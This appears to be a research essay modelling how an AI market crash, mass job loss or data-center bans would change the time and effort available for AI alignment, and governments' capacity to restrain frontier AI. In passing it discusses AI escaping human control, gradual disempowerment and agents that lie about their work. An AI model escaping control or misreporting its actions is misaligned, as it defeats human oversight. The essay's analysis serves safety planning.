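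- Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023, after a year of layoffs, and moved most of the members to generative AI.
- Meta cut about 600 AI jobs in October 2025. The cuts affected its long-standing research laboratory and its product and infrastructure teams, but spared the new group building its most advanced models.
- OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team in May 2024 after the team's leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, said the team had struggled to get compute.

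OpenAI's revenue was growing quickly in 2024, so alignment teams can lose resources even when money isn't short. The other cases are weaker evidence because ethics teams mostly work on problems such as bias in products, and neither Microsoft nor Meta was close to running out of money. The 2025 cuts at Meta suggest that companies protect their frontier models more than they single out safety teams for cuts.

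Some alignment work would be safer from cuts than the rest. Businesses don't want an agent that deletes their files or lies about what it has done, so research that makes current models more reliable helps laboratories sell them. Laboratories also need some safety staff to comply with laws such as California's. But research on how to control AI far more capable than today's brings in no revenue, so a crash could cut it. Much of this research is conceptual work, which most needs people because AI is slowest to take it over.

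### Money for researchers outside the laboratories

Much of the philanthropic money for alignment research comes from technology shares. Coefficient Giving, long one of the field's largest funders, began as a way to give away the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. New donations will depend even more on AI. An estimate cited in Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* puts the new philanthropic assets at $370 billion, mainly from Anthropic and OpenAI selling shares to the public. The Next Web points out that the money comes from the same few companies whether founders, employees or the companies give it.

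Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, a pledge worth $112 billion at the offer price (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. If the shares lost 60% of their value before then, the founders' pledge would be worth about $45 billion. The pledge is also voluntary, and the founders can revoke it (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*).

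Even $45 billion would be far more than alignment charities have ever had, though much of it will go to causes such as global health. A crash would therefore mostly reduce the donations that charities expect rather than the money they already have. Charities that hire staff before the donations arrive are most at risk.

AI safety research went through something similar in 2022. Meta's shares lost nearly two-thirds of their value that year, and in November the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, ending a fund that had promised large grants for AI safety and related work. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, paused most new commitments in the same area while it worked out what to do. Some researchers lost funding they had counted on.

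Cheaper chips could make up for some of this. If the rent for chips fell by two-thirds and a researcher's grant fell by half, the grant would buy 50% more computing than before. The researcher could run more experiments on models that anyone can download, but would still need a laboratory's permission to study its newest models closely. A crash might also put many skilled AI researchers out of work, and some could move into alignment if there were money to hire them.

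### Whether a shortage of money leads to earlier releases

A laboratory that needs revenue has a reason to sell a model before testing it properly. OpenAI has already dropped one restriction under financial pressure. Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026) reports that the company began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, although Altman had called the idea "unsettling" and said it would be a last resort. Advertising isn't a catastrophic risk, but the reversal suggests that financial pressure could weaken other voluntary commitments too. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) predicts that shareholder pressure will also test Anthropic's commitments.

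OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra on safety grounds in a quarter when it lost more than it earned, but it could still expect investors to cover those losses. A company with a few months of cash left would find the same decision much harder.

Pressure to earn money can also lead a laboratory to put less effort into advancing the frontier. Leicht, in *Bubble Politics*, interprets OpenAI's 2025 release of GPT-5 as a sign that the company cared more about profiting from roughly current capabilities than about immediately advancing the public frontier. Better products from existing models would do little to shorten the time for alignment work. But laboratories short of money might instead bet their remaining resources on automated AI research. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI. If that is Anthropic's view, it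 would probably protect this work in a crash, and might have AI do more of it as researchers left.

### Slower models and weaker caution

*We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, a 2025 post, presents a crash as an opportunity. It argues that laboratories short of money would be distracted and politically weaker, journalists would turn against them, and campaigners could win restrictions that companies would otherwise block. These pressures and the loss of research compute could slow frontier AI for longer than the crash lasted.

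But a crash could also discredit people who warn about AI. If the public decided that AI had been a bubble, warnings that it might escape human control would sound like part of the same exaggeration. Laboratories might then face less pressure to be careful, even though they would still have their trained models and most of their chips.

A crash would probably harm alignment work before it slowed AI development. A company can lay off a safety team or shorten its tests within weeks, but the first models trained with much less compute might not appear for more than a year. If the time for alignment work runs out in 2027 or 2028, a crash would probably leave less of that work done and add little time to do it. If it lasts into the 2030s and investment takes five years to recover, as it did after 2000, the extra time could be worth much more than the work lost in the first year. Funders could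 help in either case by holding enough cash, rather than AI shares, to pay alignment researchers through a crash.

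## What an economic crisis does to a government's ability to govern AI

An economic crisis weakens governments as well as AI labs. To restrain frontier AI, a government needs state capacity, the ability to decide on policies, pay for them and enforce them. The table lists five parts of state capacity that a crisis can weaken.

| Part | What governing frontier AI requires | How a crisis could weaken it |
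|---|---|---|
| Leaders' attention | Quick decisions about new models and incidents, including the use of emergency powers | Failing banks, unemployment and unrest fill leaders' time |
| Money | Evaluators, inspectors, secure computers and chip tracking | Tax revenue falls while spending on benefits rises |
| Expert staff | People who can test a model and challenge a laboratory's account of it | Hiring freezes and layoffs |
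| Public trust | Voters who accept strong powers and their costs | Confidence in institutions falls |
| International cooperation | Shared limits, and inspections of each other's data centers | Governments protect their own economies and blame foreigners |

A crisis can also work the other way. Depressions and crashes have given governments powers that legislators had refused them for decades.

### What governments had to work with in 2026

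Britain's AI Security Institute is one of the world's largest government teams for testing AI, with more than 100 technical staff and an annual budget of £66 million (about $88 million). In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

The American counterpart is much smaller. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) reports that the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, known until recently as CAISI) gets $10 million a year. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, puts the center's funding at about $15 million, including a loan. IFP estimates that the center needs $84 million a year to do everything assigned to it in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, or $26 million for a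 minimal version. A technical employee costs about $350,000 a year including overheads, so $15 million would pay for about 43 and leave nothing for computing.

However, an agency's budget is a poor measure of its influence. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) reports that the administration asked Congress to raise the center's budget to $28 million for fiscal 2027. But in April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in June the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments of models. The center's officials now report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear this will let politics affect their findings, while others hope it will bring the center more money.

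Neither institute can order a company to do anything. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the British researchers have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested, but don't receive information about how companies train these models.

The US government can still block a model. In 2026 it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and it delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. According to Transformer, the center seems to have tested one of Anthropic's models days before the model went offline, but its findings had little influence. Officials and business leaders with access to the president mostly settled the matter. A crisis that gave the president more emergency powers would therefore not solve the main problem, which is that the people making these decisions don't have to listen to anyone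 who understands the models.

### Budgets and staff under austerity

A government short of money may cut inspectors because the harm from missed inspections appears later, if anyone notices it at all. After the 2008 financial crisis, the British government cut its grants to local councils, which employ the trading standards officers who enforce consumer law. The National Audit Office, which audits public spending, found in 2016 that the number of trading standards staff had fallen by 56% in seven years.

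Some financial regulators had the opposite experience. The budget of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which oversees derivatives, rose from about $112 million in 2008 to about $205 million in 2012. Derivatives had helped cause the crisis, so Congress paid for more supervision of them. In a crisis, governments may spend more on supervising the industry that voters blame and less on supervising others, though two agencies in two countries are only suggestive evidence of this.

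AI evaluators are also cheap enough for a government to protect. IFP compares its $84 million estimate with the price of one F-35 fighter jet. The center's budget was far below this while the economy was growing, so the shortage reflects political priorities more than a lack of money. A recession would hurt the expensive parts of governing AI more, such as inspecting data centers and tracking chips worldwide. The US had little capacity for this even before 2026. In 2023 the Center for a New American Security, another think tank, found that the government had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia.

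Cuts to an evaluator's parent agency could also hurt the evaluator. The budget request that would raise CAISI's budget by $17 million would also cut laboratory funding at its parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million.

Agencies take longer to rebuild their staff than their budgets. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lost nearly 1,000 people, almost a third of its workforce, after Trump took office in 2025. *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026) reports that the agency planned to hire 300 people in 2026, and that members of Congress say little is known about how it replaced the lost knowledge. In September about 250 prospective hires were still waiting for clearance, according to *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (DiMolfetta,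 2026). Politics caused these cuts, but cuts made in a recession would be just as slow to reverse.

A crash in AI shares, however, could make it easier for governments to hire AI researchers. Most of the British institute's staff can earn at most £145,000 a year, and many turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to work there. Those packages consist largely of shares, so a crash would make them worth less. During the Great Depression, President Franklin Roosevelt's new agencies hired many talented young lawyers who had few prospects at private firms. A government could do the same with AI researchers, but only if it exempted these jobs from any hiring freeze and cleared candidates within weeks.

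### Whether leaders and voters would still pay attention

A crisis would probably drain leaders' attention faster than any other resource. IFP describes how the US government improvised after Anthropic released Mythos and OpenAI released GPT-5.5. The White House set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank executives into a meeting. CISA still had no access to Mythos weeks later. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also helped decide what to do about Anthropic's models. In a financial crisis, the Treasury and the Federal Reserve would be busy rescuing banks.

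British leaders gave AI a lot of attention in late 2026. Prime Minister Andy Burnham spoke to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on 28 November. Two days later he told a parliamentary committee that it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI had grown in importance since he took office in July (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). He quoted a letter from the AI Security Institute warning that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them.

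Burnham also said there was evidence that AI had assisted a cyberattack that took services offline at the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays unemployment benefits. In a deep recession, a similar attack could interrupt payments to many more people, and ministers would have to handle the attack and the recession at once.

Voters may lose interest too. Kahn and Kotchen (2011), in *Business cycle effects on concern about climate change*, found that when a US state's unemployment rate rose, its residents searched Google less for "global warming" and more for "unemployment". In national surveys, people in states with rising unemployment were also less likely to think global warming was happening and less willing to support policies against it.

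The pattern doesn't always hold. Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, when the pandemic had shut much of the economy. They found little evidence that concern about climate change had fallen.

AI also differs from climate change because it could itself cause the unemployment, so people wouldn't have to choose between worrying about their jobs and worrying about AI. But they might care mainly about AI's effect on jobs and lose interest in the less familiar danger of a model escaping human control.

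### Voting and trust after financial crises

*Going to Extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2015) provides the broadest evidence on how crises affect politics. It covers 827 parliamentary elections in 20 rich democracies between 1870 and 2014, and tracks what happened in the five and ten years after each systemic banking crisis.

Far-right parties increased their share of the vote by about 30% in the five years after a crisis, so a party that had 10% of the vote would typically rise to 13%. Far-left parties gained less. Especially since the Second World War, government majorities also shrank, parliaments split into more parties and governments became more likely to fall. General strikes, riots and anti-government demonstrations increased sharply.

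Funke and colleagues then checked whether other downturns had the same political effects. Ordinary recessions had little or no effect, and economic disasters without a financial crash had much weaker effects.

Their definition covers only banking crises and deliberately leaves out stock market crashes. A fall in AI shares might therefore have little political effect unless the debts behind AI also brought down banks. Mass job loss without a banking crisis might look more like an ordinary recession in their data, though it could last longer than any recession they studied. Research on trade and industrial robots suggests that lasting job losses can strengthen the far right even without a financial crash.

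Most of the effects fade. Bruegel's *The predictability of political extremism* quotes the same economists as saying that the first five years after a crisis are critical, and that after a decade most measures are back near their historical averages. They later argued, in History News Network's *The Financial Crisis Is Still Empowering Far-Right Populists*, that the 2008 crisis was still helping far-right populist parties. Even if the effects fade, five years of weak government could use up most or all of the time left for alignment work.

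A smaller majority makes every controversial law harder to pass, but some AI rules may be uncontroversial. In the US, most Democrats and most Republicans think AI is developing too fast, and the House passed its bill on data centers' electricity costs almost unanimously. The greater risk may be that a divided parliament passes popular rules about jobs and electricity but never passes any for frontier models.

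Rising unemployment also tends to reduce Americans' confidence in public institutions, according to research by the economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers. A government that people distrust would have trouble persuading them that an emergency halt to AI was necessary, particularly if the evidence was secret. But lower trust doesn't always mean less support for regulation. Research by Giuliano and Spilimbergo, cited by Funke and colleagues, found that people who live through recessions trust institutions less but want governments to intervene more.

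### Cooperation between countries

Economic crises have both weakened and strengthened cooperation between countries. During the Great Depression, countries raised tariffs against each other, and an international conference in London in 1933 failed to agree on how to stabilise currencies. In November 2008, during the global financial crisis, the leaders of the G20 group of large economies met for the first time. Within about two years they had created the Financial Stability Board to coordinate regulators and had endorsed tougher capital rules for banks.

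Cooperation was easier in 2008 because every major economy was losing money, none expected to gain from letting its rivals' banks collapse, and central banks had worked together for decades. Most of these conditions don't hold for AI, which countries see as a source of military and economic power. A crisis that increased nationalism could make governments refuse inspections, which Barnett lists among the ways they could lose the option of restraint.

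Burnham wants the G20 to agree on an AI compact when Britain hosts the group in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026) says the compact's core principle is that humans always keep control of AI systems. The leaders' summit is in November 2027, and Burnham admitted the world couldn't wait until then to act. A recession before the summit would give the leaders a second urgent subject, but it might also make them more willing to meet earlier, as G20 leaders did in 2008.

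### When AI profits replace wages

AI itself could also reduce government revenue. Individual income and payroll taxes together bring in more than four-fifths of US federal revenue, while corporate income tax brings in only about a tenth.

An unmarried American who earns $80,000 a year costs an employer about $86,000 with payroll tax, and the federal government collects roughly $21,000 of that in income and payroll taxes. If AI does the same work for $30,000, the employer's profit rises by $56,000, and corporate tax at 21% brings in about $12,000. The AI company pays no income tax on its $30,000 if it is making a loss, as OpenAI was in 2026. The government then loses more than two-fifths of the revenue and may also have to pay unemployment benefits.

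The real loss could be smaller, because the worker may find another job and shareholders pay tax on dividends. Governments can also change the tax system. But they would then depend more on a few very profitable companies, and those companies could warn that any limit on AI would cause a budget shortfall.

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare AI with oil. A government that lives on oil revenue doesn't need productive, educated taxpayers, so it has less reason to spend on schools or listen to its citizens. They argue that if AI did most of the work, governments and companies everywhere would be tempted to neglect people in the same way. Norway escaped this problem partly because it was already a stable democracy when it found oil.

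*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends the argument beyond taxes. It claims that institutions serve people partly because they need people as workers, consumers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, people could lose influence over companies, culture and the state at the same time, even if no AI rebels. Companies that no longer depend on human workers could use their wealth to influence laws, and those laws could speed up the replacement of people.

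Critics have attacked both steps of this reasoning. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found that growing oil and mineral wealth did not generally make them less democratic, which weakens the comparison with oil. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, doubts that gradual disempowerment is plausible if developers can cheaply make each AI do what its user intends, because people could then use their own AI systems to understand what was happening and defend their interests. Voters also keep some power when they no longer pay much tax. Pensioners, for example, pay little payroll tax, but politicians are still afraid to cut their benefits.

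Greenblatt's objection assumes that alignment has succeeded, so it is less reassuring about whether governments can act before then, which is what matters for the alignment window.

For the next few years, though, dependence on AI companies' taxes is a small problem. OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $108 billion a year. Even a 20% tax on their revenue would raise less than half a percent of what the federal government collects. An ordinary recession would reduce federal revenue far more. In 2009, it fell by about a sixth.

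California, which has one of the strictest frontier AI laws, already depends on technology shares for tax revenue. Much of its income tax comes from very rich residents, whose incomes rise and fall with those shares. After the dot-com crash, its revenue from capital gains and stock options fell by roughly two-thirds in two years. A state government that plans its budget around tax from sales of AI companies' shares has a reason not to frighten investors.

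Governments also depend on the companies for AI itself. Britain will spend £100 million on a laboratory that uses AI to detect biological threats, and OpenAI and Anthropic will give it up to £200 million in credits for their models. This arrangement may be good for public safety, but it gives officials something to lose in a dispute with either company. A crisis that cut public budgets would make such gifts harder to refuse.

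The remedies can also conflict. Drago and Laine want AI to spread widely so that a few companies don't hold all the power, while Barnett's plan for enforceable limits relies on keeping chips in a small number of monitored data centers.

### Powers that governments gained in a crisis

Roosevelt became president in March 1933, when about a quarter of American workers were unemployed and thousands of banks had failed. Two days after taking office, he closed every bank in the country. That week, after about 40 minutes of debate in the House, Congress passed a law that approved the closure and let officials decide which banks could reopen. Within about two and a half years, the New Deal had created federal deposit insurance, a stock market regulator, legal protection for unions and public pensions. Federal civilian employment grew from about 600,000 to more than 900,000 by 1939.

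These powers would have been hard to imagine in 1928. But in 1935 the Supreme Court struck down the New Deal law that let the president approve codes of conduct for whole industries, and it could also strike down an emergency law that gave officials broad power over AI companies.

The rules that followed the 2008 crisis resemble AI governance more closely. In early 2009 US regulators tested whether the 19 largest American banks could survive a worse recession, and told ten of them to raise a combined $75 billion. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made such stress tests a regular requirement. A comparable system for AI would let government evaluators examine a laboratory's most capable models, including unreleased ones, and require the laboratory to fix any problems they found before going further.

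A government that rescues a company can gain control over it. When the US rescued General Motors in 2009, it pushed out the chief executive and took about 60% of the company. If a crash left a frontier AI laboratory needing public money, a government could demand permanent access for evaluators or a fixed share of compute for alignment research in return. It would need no new regulatory law, because the laboratory would have to accept the terms or go without the money. But a government that owned shares in a laboratory would also want them to rise, and might then be reluctant to slow the laboratory down.

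New powers can be weaker than they look. Leonard (2010), in *Ask Google*, noted the criticism that Dodd-Frank didn't deal with the root causes of the crisis. Congress loosened some of the law's rules in 2018, and in 2025 the Trump administration tried to stop most of the work of the consumer protection agency that the law had created.

### Plans, blame and timing

The Great Depression strengthened democratic government in the US and helped destroy it in Germany, so economic hardship alone doesn't determine the outcome.

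Governments handle crises better when someone has already worked out what to do. Members of Congress had proposed about 150 schemes for deposit insurance before it became law in 1933, and officials from the previous administration helped draft Roosevelt's emergency banking law. Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, proposed a consumer agency for financial products in 2007, before the crash made it possible to create one.

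Some plans for governing AI are ready or nearly ready. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to write the US testing center into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would raise the center's funding to $20 million, the most that budget rules allowed. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, offered an amendment to provide $100 million but withdrew it because he couldn't know exactly what the center would need, FedScoop reports. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that the center might suddenly grow after "some scary thing happens". The attack on Hugging Face came within weeks of the committee's vote, but in November the center's funding was still $10 million a year.

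Whether an economic crisis leads to AI regulation also depends on whom people blame. In 1933 a Senate investigation led by the lawyer Ferdinand Pecora exposed how large banks had misled investors, and the publicity helped Congress pass financial reforms. Politicians would have a similar reason to regulate AI companies if people blamed them for a crisis, but would face little pressure to regulate frontier AI if people blamed immigrants, China or the previous government.

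Politicians might instead see AI as the way out of a recession. After 2008 the British government tightened the rules for banks, but in 2011 it also began a campaign to cut regulation for other businesses in the hope of faster growth. A crisis that began outside the AI industry could lead to similar deregulation that mainly benefits AI companies.

A short crisis may end before legislators agree on anything, while a long one gives them time but drains budgets and patience. The Great Depression was still under way when Roosevelt took office, more than three years after the stock market crash of 1929. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, Congress took less than three weeks to approve $700 billion to rescue the financial system, but 22 months to pass the Dodd-Frank financial reform act. The act required regulators to write nearly 400 rules, by the law firm Davis Polk's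 count, and three years after it passed they had finished about two-fifths of them. If a crisis began in January 2027 and AI legislation followed the same timetable, the law would pass in late 2028, and most of its rules would still be unfinished in late 2031.

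## Calculating the net effect of a shock

A shock can lengthen the alignment window but reduce the total alignment work done before it closes. Let D be the capability gap between AI that can greatly speed up alignment research and AI that could escape human control. Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* calls this range the "sweet spot". Let v be the pace at which frontier AI crosses it. The window then lasts D/v. If D is 24 points on some capability scale and AI gains one point a month, the window lasts 24 months.

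The alignment work done is the length of the window times the effort per month, where effort includes people, money, compute and help from AI. If a shock lengthens the window by a fraction x and cuts effort by a fraction y, it leaves more work done only if

(1 + x)(1 − y) > 1.

Suppose a moratorium lengthens the time for alignment work from 24 months to 30, but monthly alignment effort falls by 20%. Then x is 0.25 and y is 0.2. Since 1.25 × 0.8 = 1, the total amount of alignment work stays the same despite the six extra months.

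If a shock lengthens the window for alignment work by a fraction x, the extra time can make up for a fractional loss of effort, y, of at most x/(1 + x). A window twice as long, for example, makes up for losing half the effort. The value of y should be an average over the whole window, because a laboratory that cuts its alignment team for six months and then rehires does less damage than one that never rehires.

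### From lost compute to extra months

Many shocks would slow AI progress by slowing the growth of compute. If compute growth drives half of progress and that growth halves, the rate of progress, v, falls by a quarter, and a 24-month window becomes 24/0.75 = 32 months.

One half is a reasonable starting estimate of compute's share of the combined growth from compute and better methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an estimate that the compute used to train notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate that better methods had the same effect as multiplying compute by another 3.5 each year. On a logarithmic scale, compute's share is then ln 4.1/(ln 4.1 + ln 3.5), or 53%. But the second estimate has a 95% confidence interval from about 2-fold to 37-fold, so compute's share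 could be from 28% to 68%.

Better methods may also depend on compute. Whitfill and his co-authors model the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete in half of their attempts, and assume that compute for experiments limits the search for better methods. In their model, halving the growth of compute eventually halves the growth of task length. If laboratories keep hiring at their usual rate, the growth of task length falls by about 45% instead.

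| What a halving of compute growth does | Pace of AI | A 24-month window becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Compute drives 28% of progress | 86% of normal | 28 months |
| Compute drives half of progress | 75% | 32 months |
| Compute drives 68% of progress | 66% | 36 months |
| Methods depend on compute too, but hiring continues | 55% | 44 months |
| All progress depends on compute | 50% | 48 months |

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the measured improvement in methods between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more at larger scale, which supports the longer windows. But Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that extra research labour has already roughly doubled the speed of AI progress without running into a shortage of compute. He thinks this rules out the strongest bottleneck views, though a bottleneck could still appear later. If AI researchers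 keep substituting for compute, even 28 months may be too long.

### When the slowdown starts

Chips already on order keep arriving after a crash, and a law takes time to pass. Let T be the length of the window without the shock, L the months before frontier AI slows, and s the fraction by which its pace then falls. The lengthening is

x = (1 − L/T) × s/(1 − s),

or zero if L is longer than T. A 25% slowdown that starts at once adds eight months to a 24-month window. If it starts after a year, it adds only four.

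The same delay weakens the case for a slowdown less if dangerous AI is far away. Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's forecasts of its compute, in which growth slows from about 2028. In their projection, AI that succeeds at month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and AI that succeeds 80% of the time is delayed by seven years.

### The chance of a halt

Because alignment could still be unsolved when the window closes, the chance that restraint succeeds needs its own place in the calculation. Let A be the chance that the alignment work done is enough, and R the chance that, if it isn't, people halt AI for long enough to finish. The chance of keeping control is

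1 − (1 − A)(1 − R).

If A is 50% and R is 20%, the chance is 60%. A shock that raised A to 55% but cut R to 5% would lower the chance to 57%, even though it led to more alignment work.

As a simple way to link work to A, suppose a normal window's worth of alignment work has a 50% chance of being enough, and each further window's worth halves the remaining chance of failure. Raising R from 20% to 40% then helps as much as doing about 40% more alignment work.

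### Four shocks compared

The numbers in this table are illustrative guesses, not forecasts. They start from a 24-month window, an R of 20% and the link between work and A just described.

| Shock | Window | Effort per month | Total alignment work | Chance of a halt (R) | Chance of keeping control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 months | Normal | Normal | 20% | 60% |
| Anger confined to consumer products | 24 months | −3% | −3% | 22% | 60% |
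| Construction bans without frontier rules | 25 months | −5% | No change | 20% | 60% |
| Crash with government paralysis | 28 months | −30% | −18% | 10% | 49% |
| Rapid job loss, then enforceable limits | 42 months | −10% | +58% | 40% | 80% |

Consumer anger leads to rules on chatbots, which don't change the pace of frontier AI development. Outside researchers lose some access to models, which slightly reduces alignment work, but investigations that expose incidents make a halt slightly more likely, so the effects roughly cancel out.

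**Construction bans.** The table assumes that bans cut the growth of compute by a fifth, starting after a year because most blocked data centers would not have opened sooner. A shortage of compute also prevents alignment researchers from running some experiments. The net effect is close to zero because the slowdown is small and late. If bans spread until they halved the growth of compute, 11% more alignment work would get done, assuming the same loss of effort. Cameron quotes Stephanie Aliaga, a strategist at J.P. Morgan, who expects political resistance to bring higher costs and further delays, but notes that earlier efforts to slow construction were temporary or "struggled to advance". This evidence supports a modest slowdown in the growth of compute more than a halving.

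In a crash, the growth of compute halves after a year. Alignment effort falls by 30% immediately, because laboratories cut research that earns nothing and donors' shares lose value. A government busy with banks and unemployment is also less able to enforce a halt. The time for alignment work grows by four months, but the total work done falls by almost a fifth.

**Job loss and limits.** Mass job loss leads to a law that takes effect in the sixth month and halves the pace of frontier AI. The remaining 18 months of progress then take 36 months. Some supporters of restraint want a much longer delay. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) recommends, but does not predict, that the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

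The 80% in the last row depends on the law passing and working. If rapid job loss instead produces only unrest, the window stays at 24 months, effort falls by 10% and R drops to 15%. The chance of keeping control is then 54%, worse than with no shock. On these numbers, rapid job loss helps alignment only if it has more than about a 22% chance of leading to enforceable limits. Workers who lost their jobs to trade and robots mostly voted for other things, so even a 22% chance is not safe to assume.

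### If automated AI research comes first

In the calculations so far, job losses have come early enough for a law to matter. The next table changes the order of events but keeps the other assumptions.

| Order | Limits take effect | Window without job loss | Window with job loss and limits | Change in alignment work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass job loss first | Month 6 | 24 months | 42 months | +58% |
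| Both at about the same time | Month 18 | 24 months | 30 months | +13% |
| Automated AI research first | After the window closes | 12 months | 12 months | None |

In the last row, automated AI research triples the pace of progress from the sixth month, so the remaining 18 months of progress take only six. Job losses that come a year later are too late to affect the time available for alignment work.

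Automation speeds up alignment research too, which makes up for at least some of the lost time. If alignment work also tripled in speed, the 12 months would contain as much of it as the 24 months did before. If it only doubled, because AI is slower to take over conceptual work, the total would be a quarter lower.

This also raises the value of a limit imposed late in the window. Suppose a government halved the pace in month 9, with AI research already automated and alignment work running at double speed. The window would last 15 months instead of 12. Researchers could do as much in the three extra months as in six ordinary ones, and total work would rise by a third if monthly effort did not fall. But the government would have to act within three months of the start of the acceleration.

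### The Peterson Institute scenarios

These cases can be compared with two scenarios for AI and jobs that the economists Cameron, Era Dabla-Norris and Anton Korinek describe in a 2026 analysis for the Peterson Institute for International Economics. In a "runaway scenario", AI displaces workers widely. In the other, "regulatory friction" and "public skepticism" prevent ubiquitous adoption and keep the effects on the labour market "manageable".

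Friction of this kind is good for workers but, like rules on consumer products, may do nothing to slow frontier development. It also prevents the mass job loss that might have led voters to demand limits on development. Friction would lengthen the window only if it affected v, for example because slow adoption left laboratories without the revenue to buy chips.

The job-loss case starts in the runaway scenario and could end at either 80% or 54%. A future that is worse for workers could therefore be better or worse for alignment, depending on whether limits follow and whether they come before AI research is automated.

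*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) starts from a path of AI capabilities and estimates growth, wages and unemployment from 2026 to 2030. In its modest scenario, AI raises unemployment by only about a tenth of a percentage point by 2030. Job loss that small would hardly provoke a revolt, so something else, such as a serious incident, would have to prompt any limits on AI. Estimating the effect on alignment also requires estimating how unemployment would in turn affect the pace of AI, and there is the least evidence for this step.

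### Rivals, linked shocks and an uneven pace

The window formula treats v as constant, but v probably changes. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI progress can keep accelerating without more people or compute only if each one-point gain on an index of AI capability makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has raised productivity by 9% since coding agents appeared, and they say the figure has been rising.

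Suppose the pace doubles every year. A gap that would take 24 months at a constant pace then takes 15. How much a 25% slowdown adds depends on the cause of the acceleration:

- If the pace rises with the calendar, for instance because companies bring in chips they ordered earlier, the slowdown adds three months.
- If the pace rises because more capable AI does better research, slowing AI also postpones the acceleration, and the slowdown adds five months.

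Effort isn't equally productive throughout the window either. If Bostrom is right that safety research slows after an early burst, losing the first months to a crash could set back that research more than an average rate of progress would imply. D also treats AI capability as one-dimensional, which Carlsmith warns against. A model could become dangerous at hacking well before it is much use for conceptual alignment research. The gap would then be smaller for some dangers than for others, and the smallest gap would determine when the window closes.

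Rivals could undo the time gained from limits. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, if the leader stopped, a developer with a tenth of its compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. He expects methods to improve more slowly during a pause, though automated AI research could speed up that improvement. The limits in the job-loss case last three years, so the 42-month window is realistic only if the limits also apply to foreign rivals.

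Whether a country should slow down without knowing what its rival will do depends on how likely the rival is to slow down too, and on the risk in each case. Carlsmith gives an example in which the risk of extinction is 50% if the country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the country slows down and its rival does the same with probability q, the risk is 10% × q + 60% × (1 − q), which is below 50% whenever q is above 20%. This calculation leaves out who holds power afterwards, which governments care about a great deal.

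Shocks may also arrive together. In *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong* (2026), Kristalina Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund, warns that unsettling incidents with frontier models could weaken investors' confidence and threaten financial stability. An incident that made voters want a halt might therefore also cause a financial crash that left their government too busy to impose one. *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma, 2026) draws on 26 policy games, run by the think tank RAND, about a period in which social legitimacy, economic stability and technical control might all collapse.

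Adding separate estimates for a crash and a construction ban would give the wrong answer. Both would stop many of the same data centers, so together they might slow compute growth little more than the crash alone. Their effects on alignment researchers overlap less, because a crash reduces donations and a ban makes computing scarce. If the window were still 28 months but effort fell by both 30% and 5%, alignment work would be 22% below normal.

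The calculation also ignores what people lose by waiting for the benefits of AI. Carlsmith estimates that a delay is worth it if it cuts the risk from misaligned AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point for each year of delay, depending on how much weight future generations get. The job-loss case with limits is well above that threshold, with a gain of 20 points for 18 months of delay.

### The input that matters most

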